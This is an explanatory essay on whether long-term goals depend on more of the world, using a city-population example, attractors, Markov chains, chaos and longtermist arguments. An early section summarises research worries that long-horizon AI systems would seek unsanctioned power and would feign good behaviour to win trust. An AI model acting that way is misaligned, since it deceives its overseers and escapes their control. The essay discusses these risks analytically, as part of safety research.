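# Fading effects, attractor states and how much of the world a long-term goal depends on

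## Why a long-term goal seems to depend on more of the world, and the reply

A goal's horizon is how far in the future its intended outcomes lie. Its footprint is the set of things in the world whose state affects whether the goal succeeds. According to one argument about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a longer horizon means a larger footprint, so a system with a long-term goal is harder to keep to a narrow job. The reply, which draws on moral philosophy and the study of dynamical systems (the mathematics of how things change over time), is that most influences on the world fade and a few stable conditions determine how things turn out.

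The council of a city of 1.2 million people might ask an AI system to keep the population above one million for 1 year, 50 years or 500 years. For one year, the job is nearly trivial. Barring a catastrophe, more than a million people will still live there at the end of the year whatever the system does, and a competent planner would consider only a few things, such as the water supply, the hospitals, the flood defences and perhaps the finances of the largest employer. For 50 years, the planner would also have to consider birth rates, housing costs, the industries that will replace the present ones and the country's politics. For 500 years, it is not obvious what the planner could safely ignore.

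### The widening argument

The widening argument is that a goal depends on more of the world as its horizon lengthens. It starts from the fact that every outcome has several causes, each with causes of its own. For example, a city's population depends on births, deaths and moves in and out. Moves depend on work and rents, work depends on trade, and trade depends on ports, fuel and relations between foreign governments.

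The next step in the argument is that a longer horizon gives more of these causes time to act. A disaster with a 1 in 200 chance of striking in any given year has a 0.5 per cent chance of striking in a one-year term, about 22 per cent over 50 years and about 92 per cent over 500. The effects of distant events also have more time to reach the city: a drought on another continent cannot empty it by next December, but over a century it could shift trade and migration enough to matter. To succeed, a planner must therefore model, guard against or steer more things. Even a goal about one number in one city then gives the planner a reason to take an interest in epidemics and foreign policy.

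This matters because one hope for safety is to keep capable systems narrow. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) suggests that designers might keep systems specialised even when they plan using a model of the world good enough to represent what gaining power would achieve. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. He also notes that specialised systems may cope worse when their surroundings or tasks change, and both will change over 500 years. If the widening argument is right, most of what decides the outcome would lie outside housing, so a system that the council confined to housing policy would always have a reason to act outside that restriction.

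Different writers make different parts of the argument. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) define "broadly-scoped goals" as goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. A coffee-fetching system has a reason to survive only until the coffee arrives. With a broadly-scoped final goal, they argue, the useful subgoals (acquiring resources, winning over other agents, preventing changes to the goal) would be far larger and longer-lasting. They list long timeframes and large scales separately in their definition and do not derive one from the other. In their example of the human wish for approval, they also treat approval across the world and approval across generations as separate ways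 for the wish to grow.

Carlsmith worries about long horizons because they give an AI system more time to gain and use power that people have not given it. They also make it easier to justify sacrificing something now for a later gain, such as by behaving well to win people's trust. Short-term objectives give weaker incentives to do these things, but he warns that a very capable system could still do a lot of harm in a short time. He also expects demand for systems that can run factories and companies over long periods. These points concern what the system can do with more time, and the widening argument also needs a claim about what can happen to the goal in the meantime.

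The nearest thing to a defence of that claim comes from ethics. Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued against it on the ground that those consequences branch out with no end we can see. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, his first premise is that "massive and inscrutable causal ramification" is plausibly the norm for identity-affecting actions, those that affect who comes to exist. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes Lenman's example, in which a bandit named Richard spares a pregnant woman named Angie on a whim, in what is now southern Germany a century before the birth of Jesus. Lenman supposes that Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

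Lenman reasons forwards from one act to its many effects, while the widening argument reasons backwards from one outcome to its many causes. A family tree shows how closely the two are related. Shiller estimates that Hitler had on the order of 2<sup>100</sup> lines of descent from people of Angie's generation. This vastly exceeds the number of people then alive, so most people of that era who had any 20th-century descendants were ancestors of Hitler. If any one of a very large number of these people had died young, he would never have been born. A single birth therefore depended on a good part of the population two thousand years earlier.

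The argument that a long-term goal depends on more of the world combines claims from several sources, none of which makes the whole argument. Lenman argues that the effects of actions spread over time, and Ngo and colleagues and Carlsmith link long time horizons to power-seeking.

### The reply: a ball in a bowl

The family tree tracks particular people, but the council asked only for a certain number of residents. A flood that kills a few thousand residents permanently changes who lives in the city, but it may have no lasting effect on how many people live there.

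A ball in a bowl shows how that can happen. A ball released anywhere inside the rim rolls about for a while, then comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is an attractor, meaning a state or set of states that a system moves towards from many starting points. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the system ends up there, which here is everything inside the rim. A restoring force pushes a system back towards its attractor after a disturbance, and here that force is gravity acting along the slope. If someone flicks the ball, it rolls back, and once friction has stopped it, nobody could tell from its position that anyone had touched it.

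If two bowls sit side by side with a ridge between them, a ball released from rest will settle in one or the other, depending only on which side of the ridge it started. Two balls released from opposite edges of the same bowl end up in the same place, but two released very close together end up a bowl's width apart if the ridge is between them. You need a ball's exact position and the slope under it to predict where it will be in half a second, but you only need to know which bowl it is in to predict where it will be in an hour.

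The reply is a strong one in the case of the city. After a flood some people leave, rents fall, employers with vacancies raise wages, and other people move in. As long as the harbour, the farmland and the industries can support about 1.2 million inhabitants, the population drifts back to that level. Real cities have recovered from far worse. Thorstad notes in *The scope of longtermism* that Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. On this picture, the population in year 500 depends on little more than whether some blow is heavy enough to push the city into a different stable state, such as abandonment, and on slow variables. These are background conditions, such as the depth of the harbour and the regional climate, that change little over short periods and shape which attractors exist. The effects of most of the disturbances that worried the planner would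 fade. The footprint at 500 years could even be smaller than the footprint at 5, when the last flood still affects the population.

In 1903, G. E. Moore suggested an early version of this idea, that later events depend more and more on circumstances "which are the same, whichever action we adopt".

The reply helps less with the goal as the council worded it. The council asked the system to keep the population above a million, so a drop below that in year 3 breaks the 500-year goal even if the city has recovered by year 20. If the goal were only about the population in year 500, early drops that faded by then would not matter. The level the city returns to also has to be above a million. If the harbour silts up until the region can support only 800,000 people, the population will tend to fall back towards that level, and the system will have to counteract this every year.

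### Three meanings of "washing out"

Washing out is the fading of an action's effects over time. Philosophers mean at least three things by this, and one of them supports the reply much better than the others do.

In one sense, an effect fades when the actual difference disappears, so that two histories that diverged because of an action become the same again. Suppose the council pays a thousand families to move in, and fifty years later the population is exactly what it would have been without them. J. J. C. Smart had this in mind in 1973 when he wrote that remote consequences approximate to zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond". Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, thinks this is plainly false of history as a whole. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change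 which sperm reaches the egg, so a different child is born and lives a different life.

Greaves also rejects the hope that all these later effects will cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects: about 8 units after 100 effects, about 80 after 10,000. This seems right, but the calculation assumes that nothing pulls the total back towards zero. That assumption is fair for the overall value of everything that follows from an act, but poor for a quantity that tends to return to a stable level after a disturbance, as the population of a thriving city may.

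Sometimes only the expected difference disappears, meaning the gap between the probability-weighted averages of the two sets of possible histories. Shiller gives the example of putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck, shuffling fairly and drawing a card. Your action may well change which card you draw, but every card is still as likely as before. He thinks that chance events between Richard's day and the 20th century may have had much the same effect, so that sparing Angie raised the probability of Hitler's birth without changing the probability that someone just like him would be born. To measure such changes, he adds up the differences in probability across a list of outcomes and halves the sum. By this measure, a way of tossing a coin that gives heads 60 per cent of the time differs from a fair toss by 0.1. His argument requires physics to contain a lot of genuine chance, so it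 fails if determinism is true.

A third possibility is that the difference is real and lasting, but we cannot tell whether it is good or bad. Thorstad's example is the Roman sack of Carthage, which had a major effect on the lives of people today, though it is still very hard to say whether that effect was good or bad. Thorstad reserves the phrase "washing out" for what he thinks follows from this kind of ignorance. If good and bad long-run effects look about equally likely on our evidence, they largely cancel when we calculate expected value. This reasoning requires treating "we have no idea" as close to even odds, which Lenman refused to do. The probabilities here also describe an agent's evidence, whereas Shiller's describe the world.

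The city's population stops depending on an event only when the actual difference the event makes disappears. Suppose that a trivial event today leads to 700,000 inhabitants in some histories and 1.4 million in others, with the same average as if it had never happened. The expected difference is zero, but the council's goal still depends on that event. Similarly, a new bridge belongs to the footprint even if nobody can tell whether it will bring people in or help them leave.

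### Three questions about one goal

Both sides of the dispute tend not to distinguish between what the outcome depends on, what the agent can predictably change, and what the agent must watch or control. For example, the city's population depends on whether a large asteroid hits the Earth. Thorstad cites an estimate that asteroids more than a kilometre across do so about once in 600,000 years, which makes the chance over 500 years roughly 1 in 1,200. A system with a municipal budget can do almost nothing about such an impact. It also doesn't need to watch for one, because astronomers have already mapped about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, at a cost of $70 million.

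Most of the philosophical literature on long-run effects is about predictable change. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney examines whether our choices can foreseeably improve the far future, and he separates two reasons for doubt. The control challenge is that perhaps even someone who knew the objective chances of every outcome could do nothing that made a substantial difference. The epistemic challenge is that perhaps some actions would make a substantial difference, but we cannot identify them. Tarsney finds the epistemic challenge much more plausible. He points out that a person with ordinary powers who knew the chances perfectly could write instructions for key people and institutions, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow the instructions.

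That example is a problem for any argument that uses our poor foresight as evidence of small footprints. If small acts can change the course of centuries, the outcome depends on the same enormous set of things whether an agent is ignorant and can steer almost nothing or is well informed and can steer a great deal. A more capable planner may also be able to predict what people today cannot.

The widening argument also has a gap, because an outcome can depend on things the agent doesn't have to manage. The city depends on the sun, which no planner has to look after. It also depends on thousands of shops restocking their shelves, which shopkeepers do without being told. The agent needs to manage a cause only if nothing else keeps it within bounds and intervening would help. How much of the 500-year list the system could safely ignore therefore depends largely on how fast the restoring forces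 acting on the city undo a shock, and whether those forces will still exist in the last century of that period.

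## How the effects of a disturbance fade

### Contraction

With the simplest kind of restoring force, the push back towards the attractor is proportional to the distance from it. A city that is 100,000 residents short of its usual population then gains people twice as fast as one that is 50,000 short. As an equation, this is

dx/dt = −k(x − x∗)

Here x is the population, dx/dt is the rate at which it changes, x∗ is the level it returns to, and k is the strength of the restoring force. The solution is

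x(t) − x∗ = (x(0) − x∗)e<sup>−kt</sup>

so the displacement shrinks by the same proportion every year. Mathematicians call this contraction. Suppose that k is 0.1 per year and a flood drives 100,000 people out of the city of 1.2 million. Half of the gap closes in about 7 years. After 50 years the city is about 670 people short, and after 100 years it is short by 4 or 5.

The flood's effect is the difference between this history and one that has no flood but is otherwise the same. If you subtract one equation from the other, x∗ drops out, and the gap between the two populations also shrinks as e<sup>−kt</sup>. This holds even if x∗ is changing. If the harbour silts up, for example, the population falls towards 800,000 in both histories, and the gap still closes. The silt has a lasting effect because it changes x∗, whereas the flood's effect fades because the flood changed only x.

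All of this requires k to be positive. If k is zero, nothing pushes the population back, and the city stays 100,000 people short permanently. If k is negative, the gap grows, as when people leave, shops close, and the closures lead more people to leave. Parts of the same city can recover at different speeds. New tenants might fill the empty flats within five years, while a shipbuilding trade that has lost its skilled workers might need two generations. If the parts affect one another, the slowest usually determines how long traces of the flood remain. The formula is an approximation that works best for small displacements. A large enough displacement could send the city towards a different attractor.

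### Mixing

Chance can also remove the influence of a starting point. Suppose the city's port is either open or shut in a given year. Each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a storm blocks the entrance, a 30 per cent chance that a dredging crew clears it, and a 60 per cent chance that neither happens and the port stays as it was. The port's condition in year 0 affects its condition in year t only if no storm or crew has come in between. The chance of that is 0.6<sup>t</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent after 10 years.

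The port is an example of a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Let a be the chance that an open port shuts within the year, and b the chance that a shut port opens. If p is the chance that the port is open this year, the chance for next year is

(1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

If two histories start with different values of p, the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − a − b each year, so after t years it is (1 − a − b)<sup>t</sup> times its original size. With a at 0.1 and b at 0.3, the factor is 0.6, and the chance that the port is open approaches b/(a + b), or 75 per cent, from any starting state. If a and b are both zero, the factor is 1 and the starting state lasts for ever. Tarsney's model of the far future has the same kind of exponential decay.

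The gap that shrinks here is between probabilities, so it is the expected difference. With more than two states, the gap may shrink less evenly, but it still cannot grow. According to *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems* (2015), relative information, a common measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, never increases under a Markov process.

The actual difference between the two histories may persist. If storms and dredging crews come in the same years in both, the first storm or crew to arrive leaves both ports in the same condition, and they stay alike from then on. But the event that made the histories diverge may also change when the storms come. The port's condition in one history is then unrelated to its condition in the other, and in any year long after the event there is a 37.5 per cent chance (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) that the port is open in one and shut in the other. That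 chance does not fall with time, however small the original event was.

### A city with a shock every year

Real cities have both a restoring force and a steady supply of luck, good and bad. A simple model of this is

x(t + 1) = 0.9x(t) + a random shock

where x is the number of residents above or below 1.2 million, in units of ten thousand. Each year a tenth of the gap closes and a new shock arrives. The shocks are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, which means that a typical shock adds or removes about 10,000 people.

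A displacement of 10, as large as the flood's 100,000 people, shrinks after 50 years to 10 × 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.05, which is about 500 people. The restoring force reduces the effects of later shocks in the same way. The effect of each shock falls to 0.9 of its original size after one year, about 0.35 after ten years and about 0.005 after 50 years.

The variances of independent shocks add up (variance is the square of the standard deviation). The total approaches

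1 + 0.81 + 0.81<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/0.19 ≈ 5.3

and the square root of this gives a long-run standard deviation of about 2.3. Fifty years after the flood, the population is therefore typically about 23,000 away from 1.2 million, and the flood accounts for only about 500 of that. The last 20 shocks supply 1 − 0.81<sup>20</sup>, or about 98.5 per cent, of the variance.

The population in year 50 therefore depends mostly on the luck of years 31 to 50, and the population in year 500 depends mostly on the luck of years 481 to 500. The widening argument is wrong about this city, because a horizon ten times as long does not increase the number of shocks that matter. But the population in year 500 still depends on luck as much as the population in year 50 does. A bad harvest in year 495 affects it as much as one in year 45 affects the population in year 50.

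The result depends heavily on the 0.9. The table shows what happens with other values.

| Share of a gap left after one year | Left of a displacement of 10 after 50 years | Left after 500 years | Long-run standard deviation | Recent shocks supplying about 98.5% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | under 0.001 | 2.3 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 0.07 | 7.1 | about 210 |
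| 1 | 10 | 10 | grows without limit (22 after 500 years) | nearly all since the start |

In the bottom row, shocks never fade, so the number that matter grows in proportion to the horizon. The widening argument holds for such a city. It would be hard to tell from 50 years of records whether a city belonged in the bottom row or the one above it, because at 0.99 a gap takes 69 years to halve.

As with the port, the flood's actual effect is larger if it also changes later random shocks, for example by changing who lives in the city and what they decide. The histories with and without the flood then get unrelated shocks, and their populations typically differ by about 32,000 in any late year, even though the expected difference has almost disappeared. The exact number of residents in year 500 therefore depends on trivial events in year 1, but those events hardly affect whether it is above one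 million, because one million is almost nine standard deviations below the usual level. This assumes that very large shocks are as rare as a bell curve implies, but real disasters are more common.

### Loss of information about the past

Another way to measure fading is by how much someone could learn about an early state from a later one. In the University of Notre Dame news item *Notre Dame physicists explore how well we can know the past*, the physicist Dervis Can Vural gives the example of a sugar cube in water. Anyone who knows the cube's shape can easily predict how the concentration of sugar will change, but it is very difficult to work out the shape from a cup of sweet water. Both are true because cubes of many shapes end up as the same sweet water.

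The philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel study this kind of loss in evolution. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, measure it with mutual information, which is how much, on average, you learn about one variable by observing another. For variables X and Y, it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

where p(x,y) is the probability that X = x and Y = y together, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. If X and Y are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total.

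One of the two main tools is the data processing inequality. If an early event D affects a late event E only through something in between, P, then the mutual information I(D;E) cannot be larger than I(D;P). For example, if one clerk copies a parish register and a second clerk copies the copy, nobody can learn more about the original from the second copy than from the first. This holds even if the two clerks work differently or make different kinds of mistakes.

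The inequality rules out a gain in information but allows some information to last forever. Under four conditions, the Markov chain convergence theorem guarantees that mutual information between past and present falls towards zero exponentially fast. The probabilities of moving between states must stay constant, it must be possible to get from every state to every other, the system must not be locked into a fixed cycle, and the present state must contain everything about the past that bears on the future. Societies probably break the first condition, since new technologies and laws change how likely one state is to follow another.

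Sober and Steel give an example with two states, 0 and 1. At each step, a system in state 0 stays there with probability 0.96, and a system in state 1 stays there with probability 0.98. After one step, a system that started in 0 is 48 times as likely to be in 0 as a system that started in 1 (0.96/0.02). They cite a convention that treats a ratio of 8 or more as strong evidence. The ratio is below 8 after six steps and about 4.5 after ten. After 50 steps it is about 1.14, so finding the system in state 0 is almost no evidence of where it started.

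The information survives if the system can enter a state it never leaves. Sober and Steel use a model of a population of fixed size in which every individual has trait A or trait B. At each step, one individual produces a copy of itself and one dies. Without mutation, a population in which everyone has A will stay that way forever. Suppose that reproduction and death are random and that everyone now has A. An earlier population in which everyone had A makes this 20 times as probable as one in which only 5 per cent did, no matter how long ago that was. With even a little mutation, the population can get from any state to any other, and this evidence eventually disappears too.

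Natural selection can destroy or preserve evidence of a population's past. Suppose all ten members of a population now have trait A, and there is no mutation. With random reproduction, this outcome is 4 times as likely if eight members had A in the distant past as if two did. Sober and Steel's formulas give a ratio of about 1.1 when individuals with the rarer trait have an advantage, and about 50 when those with the more common trait do. Selection for the rarer trait pushes the population back towards an even mix, which removes nearly all trace of the starting numbers. Selection for the more common trait pushes it away from an even mix, so an early majority usually lasts.

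Copying also preserves information. An ancient ancestor with a hundred living descendants may have left better evidence of its traits than a more recent ancestor with only two, because each descendant is a separate, partly unreliable record.

The guarantee that information cannot increase applies only to a complete description of the system. Suppose the city signs a treaty this year that will open a new port in year 20. The population in year 1 gives no evidence of whether the city signed, but the population in year 30 may give a lot. The information existed all along in the treaty, but it was missing from the early population figures. An event's effect on a single number can therefore grow for decades before it fades.

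### Sensitivity and fading in the same system

In most of the examples so far, small differences shrink or stay the same size. In many real systems they grow, but some effects can still fade. The best-known example comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, whose *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) examined a simple model of a layer of fluid with a warm lower surface and a cool upper one, in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks. He adapted it from a larger model by Barry Saltzman, which had seven variables, according to Lewis (2024). In some of Saltzman's runs, all but three of the variables faded to zero, while those three kept fluctuating irregularly.

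Lorenz kept three variables and gave them these equations:

dX/dt = −10X + 10Y

dY/dt = −XZ + 28X − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X is the strength of the circulation, and its sign shows which way the fluid turns. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z measures how far the temperature departs from an even gradient between bottom and top. Nothing in the equations is random. In Lorenz's computer run, the flow circled one steady pattern in slowly growing swings for about 1,650 steps. It then began to switch direction at irregular intervals, sometimes after one swing and sometimes after three or more.

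Lorenz plotted each peak of Z against the next one to see how small differences behave. The points lay on a curve steeper than 45 degrees everywhere, so a small gap between two runs grows from each peak to the next. His simplified version doubles a number between 0 and 1 and, if the result is above 1, subtracts it from 2. A gap of one thousandth doubles at each step and is about half the whole range after nine steps.

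Yet the same equations also shrink the volume of any small cloud of starting points in a space with one axis for each variable. The rate is constant wherever the cloud is, and Lorenz calculated that one typical circuit reduces the volume to 0.00007 of its previous size. Small differences can still grow because the flow stretches the cloud in one direction while squeezing it much harder in another. If the cloud doubles in length during a circuit and keeps its width, its thickness must shrink by a factor of nearly 30,000. The cloud ends up on what look like two thin, connected sheets, one for each direction of turning, and runs that start well away from the sheets soon reach them too. A displacement off the sheets therefore fades almost at once, while a displacement along them grows until the two runs are in quite different places.

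The actual difference between two such runs never settles to zero, but the expected difference fades if there is any uncertainty about the starting point. Someone who knows the starting point only to within a thousandth will give roughly even odds on which way the fluid is turning after enough circuits, and would do the same for almost any other starting point. The long-run averages also agree. Reversing the signs of X and Y leaves the equations unchanged, so a long run spends about half its time turning each way. Lorenz noted that the statistics of turbulence are often regular even when its details are not.

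He cautioned that his conclusions rested on a finite computer run, not a mathematical proof. They implied that precise forecasts of the sufficiently distant future were impossible without exact knowledge of the present, but he could not say how distant. He thought that for the real atmosphere it could be a few days or a few centuries.

### Weather and climate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) repeats the usual illustration, in which a butterfly flaps its wings in Argentina and causes a tornado in Texas three weeks later. In an otherwise identical world without the butterfly, that tornado does not happen. But nobody expects the butterfly to change how many tornadoes Texas has in an average decade. Whether the butterfly's effect fades therefore depends on whether we describe the air in enough detail to include individual tornadoes, as we do for weather, or only their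 average frequency, as we do for climate.

The climate depends on slow variables, such as the strength of sunlight, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air and the position of the mountains. In the convection model, the corresponding variable is the number set to 28, which measures how strongly the temperature difference drives the fluid. Lorenz's analysis shows that steady circulation is stable when this number is 20, so small disturbances to it die out. Below 1, the circulation stops. Changing the number alters the pattern of every run. If it stays at 28, a different starting point only changes the order of events within the same pattern.

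Weather and climate are not completely separate. Weather still affects a climate average, although less as the averaging period gets longer. If each year's rainfall varied independently, the 30-year average would vary less than a fifth as much as a single year's rainfall. The deep ocean also changes so slowly that its present state may affect average temperatures for centuries.

A council deciding how high to build a flood wall needs to know how often five-metre surges come, but not the dates. Its engineers can estimate the frequency from the climate. But if the goal is that no surge tops the wall in 500 years, success depends on the worst day in that period. Whether a surge that high occurs depends on the weather as well as the climate, which determines only its probability.

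### What survives at a distance

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has tried to describe in general terms which information survives. He argues that the abstractions people use in daily practice usually summarise the information about one part of the world that is relevant "far away", in time or in space.

His Telephone Theorem is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. It applies to any chain in which each message depends only on the one before. Information about the first message never increases along the line, so it eventually levels off, possibly at zero. According to the theorem, any information left in the limit must be carried by some feature that each message shares almost perfectly with the next. For example, if the players garble the words but always preserve the length of the message, someone far down the line can still work out how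 long the original was.

Part of this is close to trivial, because the data processing inequality rules out a gain in information, and a quantity that can't rise or go below zero has to level off. The requirement of near-perfect copying adds more, but it applies to an infinitely long line and doesn't give the rate of loss. If a feature has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each step intact, it is lost in the limit, but after 500 steps there is still a 61 per cent chance that it has never been damaged. If each step is a year, a 500-year goal may depend on many features that the theorem classes as lost.

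In the theorem, a "message" must include everything that could carry information from an earlier time to a later one, such as the other players' memories and the old books on the shelf. The theorem therefore still holds when a player who misheard asks again, or when a forgotten idea returns because someone opens one of those books. For a whole society, the message would have to include an enormous number of things. The theorem also concerns information about one fixed starting point, so it does not show that a single short summary would be enough to predict every distant thing.

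The average of many poor copies can also be as accurate as one good copy. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a third, throws the third away, and repeats this with each new piece, with a typical error of one millimetre in each cut. After 20 rounds there are about a million strings, each typically 4.5 millimetres off the original length. But their average length is only about one millimetre off, and further rounds hardly make it worse.

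Wentworth also argues that chaos induces abstractions. His example is a frictionless billiard table on which balls collide without losing energy. If the balls have radius R and are a distance L apart, each collision multiplies a small error in the angle by roughly L/2R. With balls 5 centimetres wide and 50 centimetres apart, the error grows tenfold each time, so a millionth of a degree becomes a whole degree after six collisions. Soon nobody can predict where the balls will be, but their total energy is the same as at the start. Similarly, the energy, volume and number of molecules of a gas in a sealed, insulated box are enough for long-range predictions, because uncertainty about everything else grows until the other details no longer help.

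Unlike the convection model, this table has no friction, so nothing contracts. Someone who knew every position and velocity exactly could in principle calculate the past and the future equally well, as APS Physics' *Why We Can't Remember the Future* explains. *The Bayesian Second Law of Thermodynamics* distinguishes two kinds of entropy. In a perfectly isolated system, the Gibbs entropy, which reflects how much we know about the system's exact state, stays constant, while the Boltzmann entropy, which is based on a coarser description, tends to rise. The balls' starting arrangement therefore still affects where every ball is, but our ability to predict fades because the details are too fine for anyone to measure.

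### Working with a few summary quantities

A planner with a distant goal might hope to track a few quantities and ignore most of the world. In the model with yearly shocks, three numbers are enough to calculate the probabilities for the population in year 500: the usual level of 1.2 million, the factor of 0.9 and the size of a typical shock. A complete list of today's residents would barely improve the forecast.

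The list of conserved quantities may not always be short. The argument from chaos is that information about these quantities survives, but it doesn't limit how many there are. Wentworth presents our ability to divide up the world so that the summaries are short as an empirical finding, and adds that something like this must be true quite often for science to work as it does.

A summary also has to suit the goal. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, asks whether natural abstractions depend on your goals, using pressure as an example. An engineer needs to know the pressure to move a piston, but pressure is useless to someone who wants one particular molecule in the left-hand corner at noon. The council's goal is more like the engineer's. A goal that one family's descendants still live in a certain street in year 500 would be more like the goal about the molecule, since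 it depends on who meets whom in every generation.

Even a more intelligent planner could not always predict the details of a disturbance's effects. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) points out that chaos makes some predictions unreliable even for an arbitrarily intelligent system, and suggests that these include some predictions about human brains.

No law of physics keeps the city's three numbers constant, as one does for the energy of a gas in a sealed box. The 0.9 depends on landlords who cut rents when flats stand empty, employers who raise wages and governments that let people move. If changes in housing or migration law raised the 0.9 to 0.99, the typical deviation would triple, from about 23,000 people to about 71,000, and the effects of each flood would last ten times as long. To know whether the restoring force will still work in year 480, the planner would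 need to understand the institutions behind it, and these could depend on much of the world that the planner had ignored by using only the three numbers.

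## Whether far-future effects fade in expectation

A planner with a distant goal needs to know which of its actions will still matter then. Moral philosophers ask much the same question about doing good, most of them in terms of expected differences. In 1903 Moore wrote that no rational person would rely on a forecast beyond "a few centuries at most", because we know too little about causes to say how the effects of two actions will differ after that. Tarsney regards this as a concise statement of the epistemic challenge, though Moore was making a different point. Moore's remark is about what we can foresee, so it would be true even if every effect lasted forever.

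### Unknown effects that cancel and unknown effects that do not

Effects on who is born are the clearest case of actual differences that last. If a delay of a few seconds leads to the birth of a different child, no restoring force pushes the world back towards the child who would otherwise have existed. Each parent can pass on about 8 million combinations of chromosomes (2<sup>23</sup>), so one couple can have some 70 trillion genetically different children, and a later conception will almost never produce that child. The new child grows up, delays other people, takes jobs that someone else would have had and perhaps has children, all of which changes the timing of more conceptions. After enough generations, the histories with and without the delay may have no newborns in common, even if their populations are the same size.

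Thorstad accepts that ordinary actions change the identities of many future people. He doubts that this changes the value of the future much, since a world with different people may go about as well as the original one would have.

Whether the expected difference also lasts depends on what we know. Greaves distinguishes two kinds of case. In the first, which she calls simple cluelessness, we have no reason to think a far-future effect more likely to follow from one act than from the other. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking on. With no reason to think either more likely, the two possibilities cancel in the expected difference, however large the actual difference turns out to be.

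In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides, and they rest on different evidence, so there is no reason to expect them to balance exactly. Thorstad mentions that a programme to distribute bed nets affects population size, economic growth and government services, as well as deaths from malaria. Someone could argue that healthier children will make a country richer, or that charities will weaken its government by doing the government's job. One sign that such arguments don't balance exactly is that a small extra benefit doesn't settle the matter. If two options were exactly equal, learning that one of them also saved ten dollars would make it the better choice, but few people who are torn about the long-run effects of bed nets would choose an option because it saved ten dollars.

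In such cases we don't know how to calculate the expected difference, or even whether it is positive or negative, so we can't conclude that it has faded to zero.

### The washing-out hypothesis

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future, which could begin as little as 100 years from now. A natural reason to doubt this is what they call the "washing-out hypothesis", which holds that the expected difference in value between two actions shrinks over time, so fast that near-term effects usually contribute most to the total. They set aside the version about actual rather than expected differences, which they consider false because of the work on cluelessness.

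How fast the expected difference shrinks matters as much as whether it shrinks. If it falls by 5 per cent a year, less than 1 per cent of the total comes after year 100. If it falls by 1 per cent a year, 37 per cent does. If it instead falls in inverse proportion to time, the difference in year 1,000 is a tenth of the difference in year 100. The years from 100 to 1,000,000 would then contribute about twice as much as the first hundred, even though the difference in any single late year would be tiny.

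Greaves and MacAskill agree that the hypothesis is true of some decisions, but argue that it fails wherever an action can influence which of several persistent states the world enters. They define a persistent state as a set of possible conditions of the world such that, once the world is in the set, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. Effects will not wash out quickly if two or more such states differ greatly in value, the world may soon settle into one of them, and we can change how likely it is to settle into each.

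Human extinction is their main example, since the chance of humanity evolving again is minuscule. They also count humanity's existence as a persistent state, because they expect it to last a very long time despite the risks. They estimate that the Spaceguard Survey, the American search for dangerous asteroids, reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> for every $100 spent. On their main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> future people, that is worth 500 million lives. On their most restricted estimate of 10<sup>14</sup>, it is worth 0.05 lives, twice the 0.025 lives that $100 saves through bed nets. Because the cheapest discoveries came first, searching for the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide would save fewer lives per $100. It would save 300,000 on the main estimate, but on the restricted one it would save 0.00003, far fewer than bed nets do.

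The answer therefore depends heavily on how long humanity will last. The restricted estimate assumes 10 billion people per century for a million years, and the higher ones assume a longer future, a larger population or both. Greaves and MacAskill add that a sceptic has to reject more than the options they list, because a society could also pay for research into better options or save its money until one appears. The sceptic must therefore be nearly certain that no worthwhile option will turn up.

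The forecasting problem may also be smaller than it looks. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* points out that the world could enter some of these states quite soon. Someone trying to prevent extinction this century needs to predict this century's events and to know that extinction is permanent, but doesn't need to predict politics thousands of years from now.

The contents list of Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 version referred to "attractor states" where the 2021 version has "persistent states". The newer term fits their definition better, which requires only that the world stays in the state once it is there, whereas an attractor draws a system in from many starting points. Tarsney gives the example of a corrosion-resistant object buried deep underground. It will probably still be there in a million years, but nothing would pull it back if somebody dug it up. Conversely, a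 city's population can have a strong tendency to return to 1.2 million and still lose that tendency within a century if the harbour silts up.

The stability that makes most disturbances fade also makes a few of them last. A society might return to its present form of government after almost any shock, but a shock that does replace that form of government may have effects for centuries. The footprint of a distant goal therefore includes anything that could move the world from one persistent state to another. Greaves and MacAskill do not try to estimate how many such things there are.

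### Large effects may be too unlikely

Thorstad gives two reasons to think that the long-run effects of most options add little to their expected value. He calls the first "rapid diminution". For most actions, larger effects are less likely than smaller ones, and the expected value depends on how quickly probability drops as effects get larger.

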